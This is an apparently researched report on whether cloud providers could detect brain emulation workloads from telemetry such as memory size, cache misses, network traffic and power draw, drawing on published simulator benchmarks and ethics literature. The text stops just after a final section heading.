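# Detecting brain emulation workloads from compute usage patterns

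## Why someone would look for brain emulations, and what can be observed

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what a brain does by carrying out the same internal steps. Nobody has yet built one of a human being, but philosophers and some neuroscientists have long argued that such a model could have a mind, and with it an interest in not being hurt, deleted or copied. If emulations of people or animals ever exist, they could run on any computer with enough hardware, so someone may want to know which computers are running them, even when the users don't want to say. One way to find out would be to examine the traces that any computation leaves: the software it loads, the memory it fills, the data it sends over a network and the electricity it draws. The observer might be a cloud operator checking its own machines, or a regulator or other outside monitor.

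### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably, following terms that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation uses any method to match the outputs of the thing it models, given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there is none.

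The chosen level of detail can vary widely. A modeler can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires past a threshold, or can track the ion channels in its membrane. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs, and hormones and non-neuronal cells may matter too. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the target's neurons. They treat accuracy separately, so an inaccurate model can still qualify as an emulation.

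Many people use "brain simulation" more loosely, to mean any computer model of neural activity, and this looser sense is more useful for detection. Suppose two programs simulate the same number of neurons and connections, but one takes its wiring from a connectome, the measured wiring diagram of a particular brain, and the other is wired at random. Only the first could be an emulation, yet both might put much the same load on the hardware, because much of what separates an emulation from other simulations is the source of its data, which memory and power readings don't show. This is inferred from the definitions rather than measured, but it seems hard to avoid.

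### What exists so far

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 researchers had made real progress toward emulation only with small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that include its body and surroundings reproduce basic behaviors. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, and models built on them predict how its feeding and grooming circuits respond. A model of an insect's entire nervous system fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip also used to train AI models. The Indian think tank ORF (2026) described a more recent demonstration in which a team recreated the fly's wiring diagram in software to mimic the animal's behavior.

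At the other extreme, groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large GPU clusters. These were feasibility tests that used simplified neurons. None could emulate a particular person, because the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses (the connections between neurons) is about a cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Human proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

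There are no real human emulations on which to train or test a detector, so any success rate measured today applies only to stand-ins. Honest users are also scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### The case for looking

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. As BioEdge reported it, the principle is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford, did not claim to know that software can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he predicted that people would not agree on the question and would find no easy proof, so he recommended a "better safe than sorry" policy. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is doing the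 equivalent to an emulated mouse. Experimenters could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

Copying makes matters worse. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the host system could erase or alter an emulation, or subject it to "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski uses a definition under which you are vulnerable to someone when you need a thing to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. You become less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers grows, or as they become less free to refuse. A stolen copy running on a hidden machine is extremely vulnerable by this definition, because its only supplier answers to nobody. Chomanski accordingly lists monitoring among the protections a society might want, along with licenses for creators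 and punishment for abusers.

Some people doubt that a brain emulation would be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation, as *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* recounts. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that experience may depend on the particular way electrical and chemical signals interact in the brain. If so, a model at the level of whole neurons would not reproduce it.

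If either is right, the welfare argument is much weaker, but there is still some reason to look for emulations. The outline of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* lists what emulated people would fear from "mind-theft": torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The last two could happen even if the copy feels nothing, since a stranger with a working model of your brain could use it to learn your secrets.

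### The case against looking

Sandberg proposed strict privacy as a remedy for illicit copying. Chomanski reports that Sandberg wanted emulated people to have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, and that he suggested encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant machines. Those measures would shut out well-meaning monitors as well as thieves. An emulated person living lawfully on an encrypted computer has as good a claim to be left alone as anyone else, and a monitor's list of where such people run would be worth stealing. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) closely ties the risks of the whole technology to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. A monitor with privileged access to every machine would give attackers another possible way in.

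Chomanski worries instead that whoever inspects the machines will be as self-interested and badly informed as everyone else. He points to studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and would rather have rival agencies compete for emulations as customers than give the job to one central body. That may work for emulations that earn money and can complain, but he concedes that it would probably fail emulated animals, which can do neither. A stolen human copy under somebody's full control seems to be in the same position.

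Monitoring would also affect ordinary customers, nearly all of whom are not running emulations. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines what US constitutional law would allow if the government made cloud companies report on the training of AI models. Lu concludes that requiring reports of objective usage, such as processing power and duration, is probably permissible. Demands for encrypted content may amount to an unreasonable search, and an order to build decryption tools probably counts as compelled speech. Requiring subjective assessments of what a customer is doing also raises problems. By the same reasoning, asking cloud companies to report how much memory a workload used and for how long would be legally safer than asking them to judge whether it contained a person.

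### What providers already record

A workload is the computation that a machine or group of machines is carrying out. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out computing power already hold non-confidential usage data that can reveal how much computing a workload has used and what type it is, for example whether a customer is training an AI model or using a finished one.

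Providers already collect usage data for billing and maintenance. They bill by machine and by the hour, so they know what hardware each customer holds and for how long, and a customer can hardly falsify that. They also log power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some log how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that companies often use these routine readings, called telemetry, to understand and tune what their customers run. They suggest that a provider ask large customers to declare their work, compare the declarations with the telemetry, and follow up where the two disagree or the classification is uncertain. Providers deliberately do not keep customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that without those, nobody can currently verify details such as which model a customer ran.

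Heim and colleagues' argument applies only in part to brain emulations. They wanted to detect the largest AI training runs, which in 2024 took tens of thousands of specialized chips, so a provider could watch only a handful of customers. An insect-scale model running on one GPU would be too small to notice this way. They also treat scientific computing as something to distinguish from AI and exclude. A brain simulation would presumably be excluded along with weather models, and someone would still have to tell them apart. Victims of copying would most want to know whose brain is being emulated, but that information is in the code and data that providers cannot inspect.

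Heim and colleagues used a 2023 US executive order as their case study, which required providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Lu notes that the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Providers need the readings for billing and maintenance regardless of the reporting rules.

### Six places to take a reading

How much a monitor can learn depends on where the readings come from.

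| Observation point | What an observer gets there | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The customer running the job | Code, input data, memory contents, results | Nothing about the job, but a customer with something to hide will not share it |
| The hypervisor (the operator's software that runs customers' virtual machines and sits outside them) | Size of each virtual machine; its use of processor, memory, disk and network; raw memory, unless encryption protects it | What the data stand for |
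| The host's hardware performance counters (processor registers that count low-level events) | Instructions run, cache misses, memory traffic, numerical precision of the arithmetic | The program's purpose and the source of its data |
| The network | Which machines exchange data, how much and when; traffic to and from the outside | Work inside a single machine; the content of encrypted messages |
| A probe on one chip's power cable | That chip's power draw from moment to moment | Memory contents; every other chip |
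| A facility power meter | Total draw of a building or hall | Which machine or customer is responsible |

Heim and colleagues discuss the readings in the hypervisor, counter and network rows, as well as power readings for clusters, single machines and individual chips. They do not discuss a cable probe, so that row is inferred from what a power reading contains. A probe is useful because a customer who controls all the software on a machine still cannot edit the reading, though the customer can change the work that produces it. The facility meter gives the least detail of the six. European rules that Heim and colleagues mention require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, but one job cannot be identified from a yearly total.

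Under two common arrangements, the provider cannot make some of the observations in the table. Some customers rent "bare-metal" machines, on which they control all the software. The provider has no hypervisor on these machines and has trouble collecting counter readings, but it still controls the network. Other customers use confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a job so that even the operator cannot read its data in memory. The operator can still measure the machine's power draw.

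All of this assumes that the emulation runs in a data center whose operator is willing to look for it. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* raises the case of people who abuse digital minds on their own computers. An outsider can observe little about a GPU in someone's home beyond the electricity bill.

### Signatures and errors

Any detector needs a signature, a measurable pattern that tends to set one kind of workload apart from others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator runs 220 jobs in a week, 20 of them brain simulations, and flags every job whose machines exchange small messages at a steady rhythm. The rhythm is the signature. The rule catches 18 of the 20 simulations, a detection rate of 90 percent, and also flags 10 of the other 200 jobs, a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It classifies almost 95 percent of the 220 jobs correctly, but more than a third of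 the 28 jobs it flags are not brain simulations.

Heim and colleagues cite a real classifier that identified, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI job used, but they are wary of it for similar reasons. Researchers in such studies mostly produced the labeled examples by running the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, so the data were cleaner than data from a working cloud. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

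Web searches found no published test of a brain emulation detector and no worked-out design for one. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* only states the need for indicators that a system is a digital mind, and for monitoring to catch the creation of systems that show them. The nearest thing to a technical proposal is a footnote in Chomanski's article. Responding to the worry that people might build emulations in secret, he says that such projects would need staff and resources, and that protection agencies would have an incentive to find inventive ways of discovering clandestine laboratories: "energy use monitoring, perhaps?"

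Anyone asking whether compute usage patterns could reveal a brain emulation has to reason from similar cases. Neuroscientists have measured how large brain simulations use the computers they run on, and security researchers have spent years trying to detect hidden cryptocurrency miners, misused supercomputers and undeclared AI training.

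## What a running brain simulation does to memory, processors and networks

Most large brain simulators run the same loop. They advance every neuron by a small step of simulated time, pass on any spikes (the brief signals that neurons send to one another), and add each spike's effect to the neurons that receive it. They often repeat this loop ten thousand times for each second of simulated brain activity. Neuroscientists have spent two decades timing it because they want it to run faster.

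Much of this work uses a 2014 model that has become the field's standard cortical benchmark. It contains all of the roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses beneath one square millimeter of cortex. Its creators wired it at random, following measured connection probabilities. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to speed up the model.

### One turn of the loop

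The update phase computes each neuron's new voltage. In the benchmark and many other large models, the neurons are of a simple type called leaky integrate-and-fire. The voltage V leaks back toward a resting value V₀ while incoming current I pushes it up or down:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I(t)

The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and R is the cell membrane's resistance. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, and the simulator resets V and briefly holds it there.

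Below the threshold the equation is linear, so a simulator can solve it exactly. If the current stays constant during a step of length h, then:

V(t + h) = V₀ + (V(t) − V₀) e^(−h/τ) + R I (1 − e^(−h/τ))

The benchmark has a τ of 10 milliseconds and usually runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The exponential is then a constant, about 0.990, which the program can compute once before the simulation starts. Each update takes a few multiplications and additions on data that the program can read in order, which a modern processor can do easily.

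A large simulation divides its neurons among many processes, which are copies of the program running in parallel, often several to a machine. The processes have to exchange spikes, but not constantly, because a spike takes time to travel from one neuron to the next. If the shortest delay between any two connected neurons is 1.5 milliseconds, each process can simulate 1.5 milliseconds of activity on its own before it has to exchange spikes with the others.

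This produces a rhythm, but its frequency varies enormously. The real-time factor of a simulation is the time it takes on the clock divided by the time it simulates, so 100 means a hundred times slower than the brain. It follows that:

exchanges per second = 1 ÷ (shortest delay × real-time factor)

In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran the cortical benchmark on two machines with a real-time factor of 0.53, meaning that each simulated second took 0.53 seconds to run. The benchmark's shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, so the machines must have exchanged spikes nearly 19,000 times a second. A model with a shortest delay of 1.5 milliseconds, running a hundred times slower than the brain, would exchange them about seven times a second. A detector that checks for only one exchange frequency would therefore miss at least one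 of these simulations.

The last phase is delivery. Each process looks up the synapses of every spike it has received. In a simulator's memory, a synapse is little more than a target neuron, a strength and a delay. The program adds the strength to a slot in the target neuron's input buffer, choosing the slot that the neuron will read once the delay has run out. (Some recent descriptions count a fourth phase, in which the program packs spikes into buffers before sending them.)

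Senk and colleagues put the benchmark's output at about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion deliveries per ten simulated seconds. In a typical step of 0.1 milliseconds, then, only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire, but their spikes require some 96,000 deliveries. The same step requires 77,000 neuron updates, so the update and delivery phases do a similar number of operations. They take different amounts of time because delivery uses memory very differently.

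### Why delivery scatters its memory reads

A processor can compute much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. To avoid waiting, it keeps copies of data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Each fetch also brings in the neighboring bytes, which works well for programs that read through memory in order. When the next piece of data isn't in the cache (a cache miss), the processor may have to wait.

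Spike delivery is close to the worst case for memory access. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using NEST, a widely used open-source simulator. NEST sorts synapses by the neuron that sends the spike, so the synapses that one spike activates are stored next to each other. But the receiving neurons are scattered across memory, because each gets input from thousands of senders and no single ordering could suit all those senders. The program therefore jumps to a new place in memory for nearly every synapse, and the list of synapses for the next spike starts somewhere else again. Pronold and colleagues call the resulting pattern practically random.

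Adding processes makes memory access more irregular. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 outgoing synapses. If the simulation runs on two processes, each holds a list of about 5,000 of them, which the processor can read in order. On 10,000 processes, each list has about one entry, so every read jumps to a different place in memory. When Pronold and colleagues went from 2 processes to 1,024, keeping the number of neurons per process constant, the time each process spent delivering spikes rose 4.5-fold.

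They then rewrote the delivery code to handle synapses in batches and request data before needing them. Together with an earlier cleanup of the same code, this cut total simulation time by 43 percent on 2 processes, 49 percent on 512 and 28 percent on 1,024. The gain was smaller at 1,024 because communication had by then become the slowest phase. On a newer generation of processors, some of these changes had no effect or slowed the program down, perhaps because those processors already fetched the right data in time.

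Processor counters show the same problem. *Performance Comparison for Neuroscience Application Benchmarks* (Herten, Hater and colleagues, 2019) reports that stalled cycles were one of the main limits on NEST's speed on an IBM machine. Most stalls occurred because data was missing from the L3 cache, the last cache before main memory. NEST also did not use the processor's vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

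The cache miss rate varies a lot, which limits its promise as a signature. Kurth and colleagues measured a rate of 25 percent with one way of spreading the program's threads over the processor cores and 43 percent with another. A detector with a 35 percent cutoff would have caught only the second. Software updates also change simulation timings. Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous benchmarking*, compared NEST 3.5 with NEST 3.8 and found that delivery time had fallen by 45 percent on a random test network and total simulation time by 60 percent on the cortical benchmark. Pronold and colleagues mention graph processing and in-memory databases as other programs that miss the cache for similar reasons.

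A simulator can avoid storing most of its synapses if a random rule generated the wiring. The program can keep the rule and the random seed, and regenerate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires. Senk and colleagues describe this as a dramatic reduction in the memory a simulator has to access. But an emulation's wiring comes from a real brain, and no practical seed will reproduce it, so the program would have to store the synapses in some form, along with any changes made as the brain learns. If this inference is right, scattered reads from a large store of synapses would be harder to remove from an emulation than from the random networks that researchers usually test. This would be an exception to the general rule that the source of the wiring doesn't affect the load on the hardware.

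### Traffic at the scale of a human brain

The most detailed figures on communication come from *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026), which describes a simulator of the same name. The Chinese researchers used it to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set how strongly each region connects to the others, and a random rule to fill in the individual synapses.

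The simulation ran as 294,912 processes, sixteen to a node. Feng and colleagues report these statistics for the messages in which processes broadcast their spikes:

| Quantity | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message size (bytes) | 357 | 0 | 53,320 |
| Receiving processes per sender | about 19,000 | 224 | about 92,000 |
| Delay before a spike takes effect (steps) | 75.7 | 1 | 354 |

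An average message is about as long as a short paragraph of text, and the average sender has to reach 6 percent of all the processes in the machine. Supercomputer networks handle such short messages badly because their links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use only about 4.4 percent of the available bandwidth.

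However, these figures describe the broadcasts before CerebroSim packs them for sending, so somebody monitoring the network would not see these messages. The program merges messages that are going the same way and relays them through intermediate processes. The long delays also let it send many spikes early, while the processors are busy computing. The packets on the wire must therefore be larger and travel between fewer pairs of processes, though Feng and colleagues don't report their sizes. They also ran a version that uses a standard library routine to send every process's spikes to all the others, leaving each receiver to filter them. The packed version ran 59 to 262 percent faster. An observer would have seen very different traffic from the two versions, even though they ran the same simulation.

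### How little arithmetic it does

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 PFlop/s, meaning 24.44 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. LineShine is capable of far more. Each node has a theoretical peak of 120.6 TFlop/s (trillion operations per second), so the share of peak was:

24.44 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.011

That is about 1.1 percent. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery as primarily memory-bound, meaning that moving data takes more time than computing with it.

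Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The fast memory in a LineShine node can supply about 8 terabytes per second, so a program needs roughly 15 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Spike delivery performs far fewer. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) store each synapse in seven bytes: four for its strength, one for its delay and two for its target. To deliver a spike through it, a program reads those seven bytes, reads a four-byte buffer slot, does one addition and writes four bytes back. That is one operation per 15 bytes, or 0.07 per byte. A program that did nothing else could reach only about 0.4 percent of a LineShine node's peak arithmetic rate, even if it read its data in perfect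 order.

This is a rough estimate for one phase. Feng and colleagues don't say how much data moved through memory, so the published figures aren't enough to calculate CerebroSim's true intensity. Neuron updates do more arithmetic per byte and presumably raise the average.

Training a large AI model, by contrast, consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the result, so the processor can use each number many times after fetching it. With n = 4,096 and two bytes per number, the intensity can approach 1,400 operations per byte, about twenty thousand times the estimate for spike delivery.

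The network traffic also differs. In the simplest form of large-scale training, each machine processes its own share of the data, then they all combine their proposed changes to the model in one collective operation. The amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, so it is the same at every step. In a brain simulation, different neurons fire at each step, so the sizes and destinations of the messages change.

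These contrasts are inferred from how the two kinds of program work, not from measurements of both on the same machine. They are also weaker for some other AI workloads. A trained language model that serves one user at a time has to read most or all of its parameters to produce each word, so it too can use a small share of a processor's peak speed, although it reads the parameters in order. Some models also send different words to different chips, which makes their network traffic less regular.

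### How design changes the pattern

Everything so far describes simple neurons on clusters of ordinary processors. Other hardware and other software can remove several of the signs.

Network traffic is the easiest sign to lose, because a simulation running on a single GPU has no second machine to exchange spikes with. The cortical benchmark fits on one gaming GPU, and Senk and colleagues list a run on such a chip that was almost four times faster than real time. An insect emulation small enough for one GPU would also send no spikes between machines.

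Larger GPU simulations do communicate, and the pattern depends on the programmer's choices. NEST GPU, the version of NEST for graphics processors, offers both direct messages between two processes and collective operations across a group. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used direct messages for a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, with one area on each of 32 GPUs, because the areas differ in size and in how much they communicate. For a uniform random network on up to 1,024 GPUs, it used collective operations, which look more like AI training. Communication also depends on how the programmer divides the neurons among GPUs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) compares ways of doing this by how many synapses cross from one chip to another, and describes a run with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs that took 65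 seconds per simulated second.

The macaque model's speed also varied between runs, which points to a sign that has little to do with layout. Its real-time factor was 15.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Golosio and colleagues attribute the variation to changes in the model's firing, which fluctuates as it would in a lightly anesthetized monkey. More spikes mean more deliveries, so the load on the hardware should rise and fall with the activity of the simulated brain. Their measurements don't establish whether an outside observer could detect this.

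GPUs raise another problem for a detector, because they do dense, regular arithmetic so fast that skipping the silent neurons may not save time. *Collapse or Preserve* (2026) tested this on an Apple chip with spiking networks built for machine learning. About 90 percent of the inputs were zero at each step, which suggested that ignoring them could give a tenfold speedup. But every version that picked out the nonzero entries from memory ran slower than one that processed every input. A program that processes every input would look much like ordinary deep learning, and emulations written in machine-learning frameworks raise the same problem.

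This is unlikely to work for large brains. In those tests a tenth of the inputs were active at each step, compared with about 0.03 percent of neurons in the cortical benchmark. The wiring is even sparser. A complete table of possible connections among 86 billion neurons would have about 7 × 10²¹ entries, and 100 trillion synapses would fill only about one in 74 million of them. Such a table might be practical for an insect-sized network, but not for a human-sized one.

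Some accelerators give every core its own memory instead of relying on caches. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the cortical benchmark on four such chips, which Graphcore designed for machine learning. Reading local memory always takes six clock cycles, whatever the order of the reads, so the cache misses that identify NEST on an ordinary processor don't occur. The benchmark ran 22.7 times faster than real time, which they report as a record. Delivery was still the slowest phase, because the additions go to unpredictable places in memory and the vector units can't speed them up. The chips also require data structures of fixed size, including the buffers that carry spikes. The study doesn't report traffic between cores, but this design suggests that it may stay nearly constant however many neurons fire, which would make it look more like AI training.

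Patterns learned from ordinary processors would be of little use on neuromorphic machines, which are designed to imitate aspects of the brain. SpiNNaker connects large numbers of small processor cores through a mesh that can copy one spike to many destinations. Its designers planned for steps of one millisecond, and it initially had to run the benchmark twenty times slower than real time to manage steps of 0.1 milliseconds. BrainScaleS-2, which uses analog circuits for its neurons, has room for 131,072 synapses per chip, so Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the benchmark would need more than 2,000 chips. But neuromorphic machines are rare, and a customer who wanted thousands of these chips would attract attention without any analysis of counters.

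Communication software can hide the rhythm of the loop. In October 2026, another team led by Guangnan Feng, first author on the CerebroSim study, published a method that lets each process compute ahead with the spikes it has instead of waiting for the others at every step (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *OACM*). If a spike arrives late, the process rewinds the affected neurons and recomputes them. If that shows an earlier spike was wrong, the process sends an "anti-spike" to cancel it. All the processes synchronize only once every 20 steps.

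The researchers tested the new method on a model of marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons. In CORTEX, the simulator they started from, communication and synchronization took up more than 70 percent of the running time on 174 machines. With the new method, nearly all the communication happened while the processors were computing. It completed 15,000 steps in 13 seconds, or about 1,150 steps per second, with only about 58 global synchronizations per second, so anyone looking for processors that pause together at every step would have found little. The researchers made the change purely for speed, and the new method ran at most 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, but this ordinary optimization also weakened a possible signature of brain emulation.

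Finally, simulators such as Arbor use more complicated neurons, representing each one as a branching tree of segments and solving equations for the voltage in each segment. Herten and colleagues found that Arbor's speed followed the hardware's floating-point throughput. Arbor used vector units well, and it ran correspondingly faster on a newer GPU with about 40 percent more arithmetic capacity. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck: Parallel sorting and refactoring* (2021), a companion to the NEST study, notes that in general the choice of neuron model shifts the load between phases of the simulation but doesn't change how neurons interact through spikes.

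More detailed simulations don't always reach a high share of a machine's peak performance, though. Feng, Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons, that reached an estimated 7.31 PFlop/s on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each node has a peak of about 3.4 TFlop/s, so the simulation ran at around 1.5 percent of peak. Nobody can predict how much arithmetic a faithful emulation would do, because the level of detail it needs is unknown.

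### Candidate signs

The ratings in the last column are judgments based on the studies above.

| Candidate sign | Evidence | What weakens or removes it | Dependence on implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered reads from a large store of synapses | Measured in NEST; inferred for emulations | Regenerating random wiring, which would not work for a measured brain; dense arithmetic in small models | Low to moderate |
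| Repeated cycle of update, exchange and delivery | Measured in NEST and on Graphcore chips | Frequency changes with speed and shortest delay; asynchronous methods blur it; a single chip keeps it off the network | Moderate |
| Load that follows the level of firing | Suggested by the macaque model's varying speed | Dense arithmetic, fixed-size buffers, or steady activity | Moderate |
| Small share of peak arithmetic | Calculated for CerebroSim at 1.1 percent | Dense arithmetic; possibly detailed neurons | Moderate |
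| Frequent cache misses and stalled processors | Measured in NEST | Thread placement, software updates, newer processors, on-chip memory | High |
| Small messages to thousands of receivers | Measured in CerebroSim before packing | Merging and relaying, placing connected neurons together, a single chip | High |
| Processors that wait for one another at every step | Measured in CORTEX as time lost to communication and synchronization | Sending spikes early; computing ahead and correcting later | High |

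## Screening jobs by size

A job's size is the easiest thing to learn about it. The provider's billing records show how much memory a customer has rented, and encrypting the memory doesn't hide its size. An emulation has to store its synapses, so a job with too little memory for a given brain can't be emulating it. The provider can therefore rule out most jobs without looking at what they do. For the jobs that remain, size is only weak evidence of emulation, because plenty of other programs also need a lot of memory.

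### Estimating the memory

To a first approximation:

memory ≈ (synapses × bytes per synapse) + (neurons × bytes per neuron)

The number of bytes per synapse depends on the programmer's choices. Li (2026) describes a simulator that uses 20 in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*: four for the target neuron, eight for the strength and eight for the delay. Schöfmann and colleagues used a seven-byte format, which shrinks to five if the program stores strengths as 16-bit numbers. They found that 16-bit strengths still gave accurate results. *Faster and Simpler SNN Simulation with Work Queues* (2019) lists only four bytes per synapse for the table of connections, but an emulation would presumably also need a separate strength for each synapse.

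Total memory use per synapse can be much higher than the size of the synapse's stored data. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) reports 25 to 32 bytes per synapse for a simulator that stores each synapse in 12 bytes, mainly because the program needs room for two copies of every synapse during setup. A reasonable range is therefore 5 to 32 bytes per synapse, with Li's 20 as a middle value. An emulation that could learn would probably need more, to keep track of each synapse's recent activity.

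Neurons add little to the memory needed to emulate a human brain. Li's simulator uses 33 bytes per neuron, not counting queues of pending spikes, so 86 billion neurons take 2.8 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes), while their synapses take petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes).

For the fruit fly, Li used a published connectome with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million contacts, or 15.1 million connections if the contacts between each pair of neurons are combined into a single strength. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the mouse brain has about 70 million neurons but warn that reliable synapse counts for whole brains are hard to find. The mouse row below therefore assumes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the rough range that Golosio and colleagues give for human cortex. The human counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

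| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | Memory at 5 bytes per synapse | At 20 bytes | At 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 15.1–54.5 million | 0.08–0.28 GB | 0.3–1.1 GB | 0.5–1.7 GB |
| Mouse | 70 million | 70–700 billion | 0.35–3.5 TB | 1.4–14 TB | 2.2–22 TB |
| Human | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 0.5–5 PB | 2–20 PB | 3.2–32 PB |

The bottom of the human range is probably too low. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17 percent, for the neocortex alone. Golosio and colleagues describe 35 trillion connections as roughly a tenth of the human cortex, which implies about 350 trillion in total.

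All these figures assume simple neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a human emulation would need between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage, depending on the level of detail. The lower figure is about 0.6 PB, close to the smallest human entry in the table. The upper figure is more than a trillion petabytes, far more than any existing computer can store. If a faithful emulation needs more detail than simple neurons provide, it will be easier to detect by size.

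### The size of actual runs

Researchers have run simulations across nearly this whole range. The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex, announced by the University of Electro-Communications (2025), used the most machines. The table below estimates the synapse data for this and other runs at 20 bytes per synapse, regardless of the format each program used.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapse data at 20 bytes each | Hardware |
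|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome (Li) | 139,255 | 15.1 million | 0.3 GB | One server, or a web browser |
| Cortical benchmark (Li) | 77,169 | 299 million | 6 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| Macaque visual cortex (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 0.48 TB | As few as 8 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 0.52 TB | 145,728 Fugaku nodes |
| Random network (Li) | 860 million | 860 billion | 17 TB | 30 servers |
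| Human-scale cerebellum (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 0.11 PB | 82,944 nodes of the K computer |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 0.96 PB | 14,012 GPUs |
| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 2 PB | 4,608 to 18,432 LineShine nodes |

A fly brain emulation fits on almost any hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a simulation of a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure for a particular task. The main exception is neuromorphic hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that needed 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, partly because the chips limit how many connections a neuron can have.

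The number of machines is a poor guide to the size of the brain being simulated. The macaque and mouse models have almost the same number of synapses, but the macaque model ran on 8 GPUs and the mouse model on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku. On average, each node handled about 62 neurons and 180,000 synapses, or less than 4 megabytes of synapse data. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that the mouse model also tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron's branching tree. This takes extra memory, but most of the nodes were presumably needed to finish the arithmetic in a reasonable time.

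Li's random network is the most worrying entry for a monitor. It has more synapses than the highest mouse estimate above, and the program stored all of them, using about 570 GB per server. Anyone who can rent 30 large servers can already get the hardware for a mouse-sized network of simple neurons. However, Li's run covered only a tenth of a second of simulated activity, and nobody has the wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain.

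The Digital Brain, also known as the Digital Twin Brain, fit in less memory than expected for its synapse count. Its GPUs had 16 GB of memory each, or 224 TB in total, which is only 4.7 bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues note that it doesn't store information about individual synapses, which would explain how it fit.

CerebroSim's whole-brain run needed at least 4,608 nodes because of its memory use. Each LineShine node has 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of ordinary memory, so 4,608 nodes have 2.65 PB, or about 26 bytes per synapse. That is within the range above, although Feng and colleagues don't say whether the program was storing all its synapses when they found this minimum.

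### Running slowly

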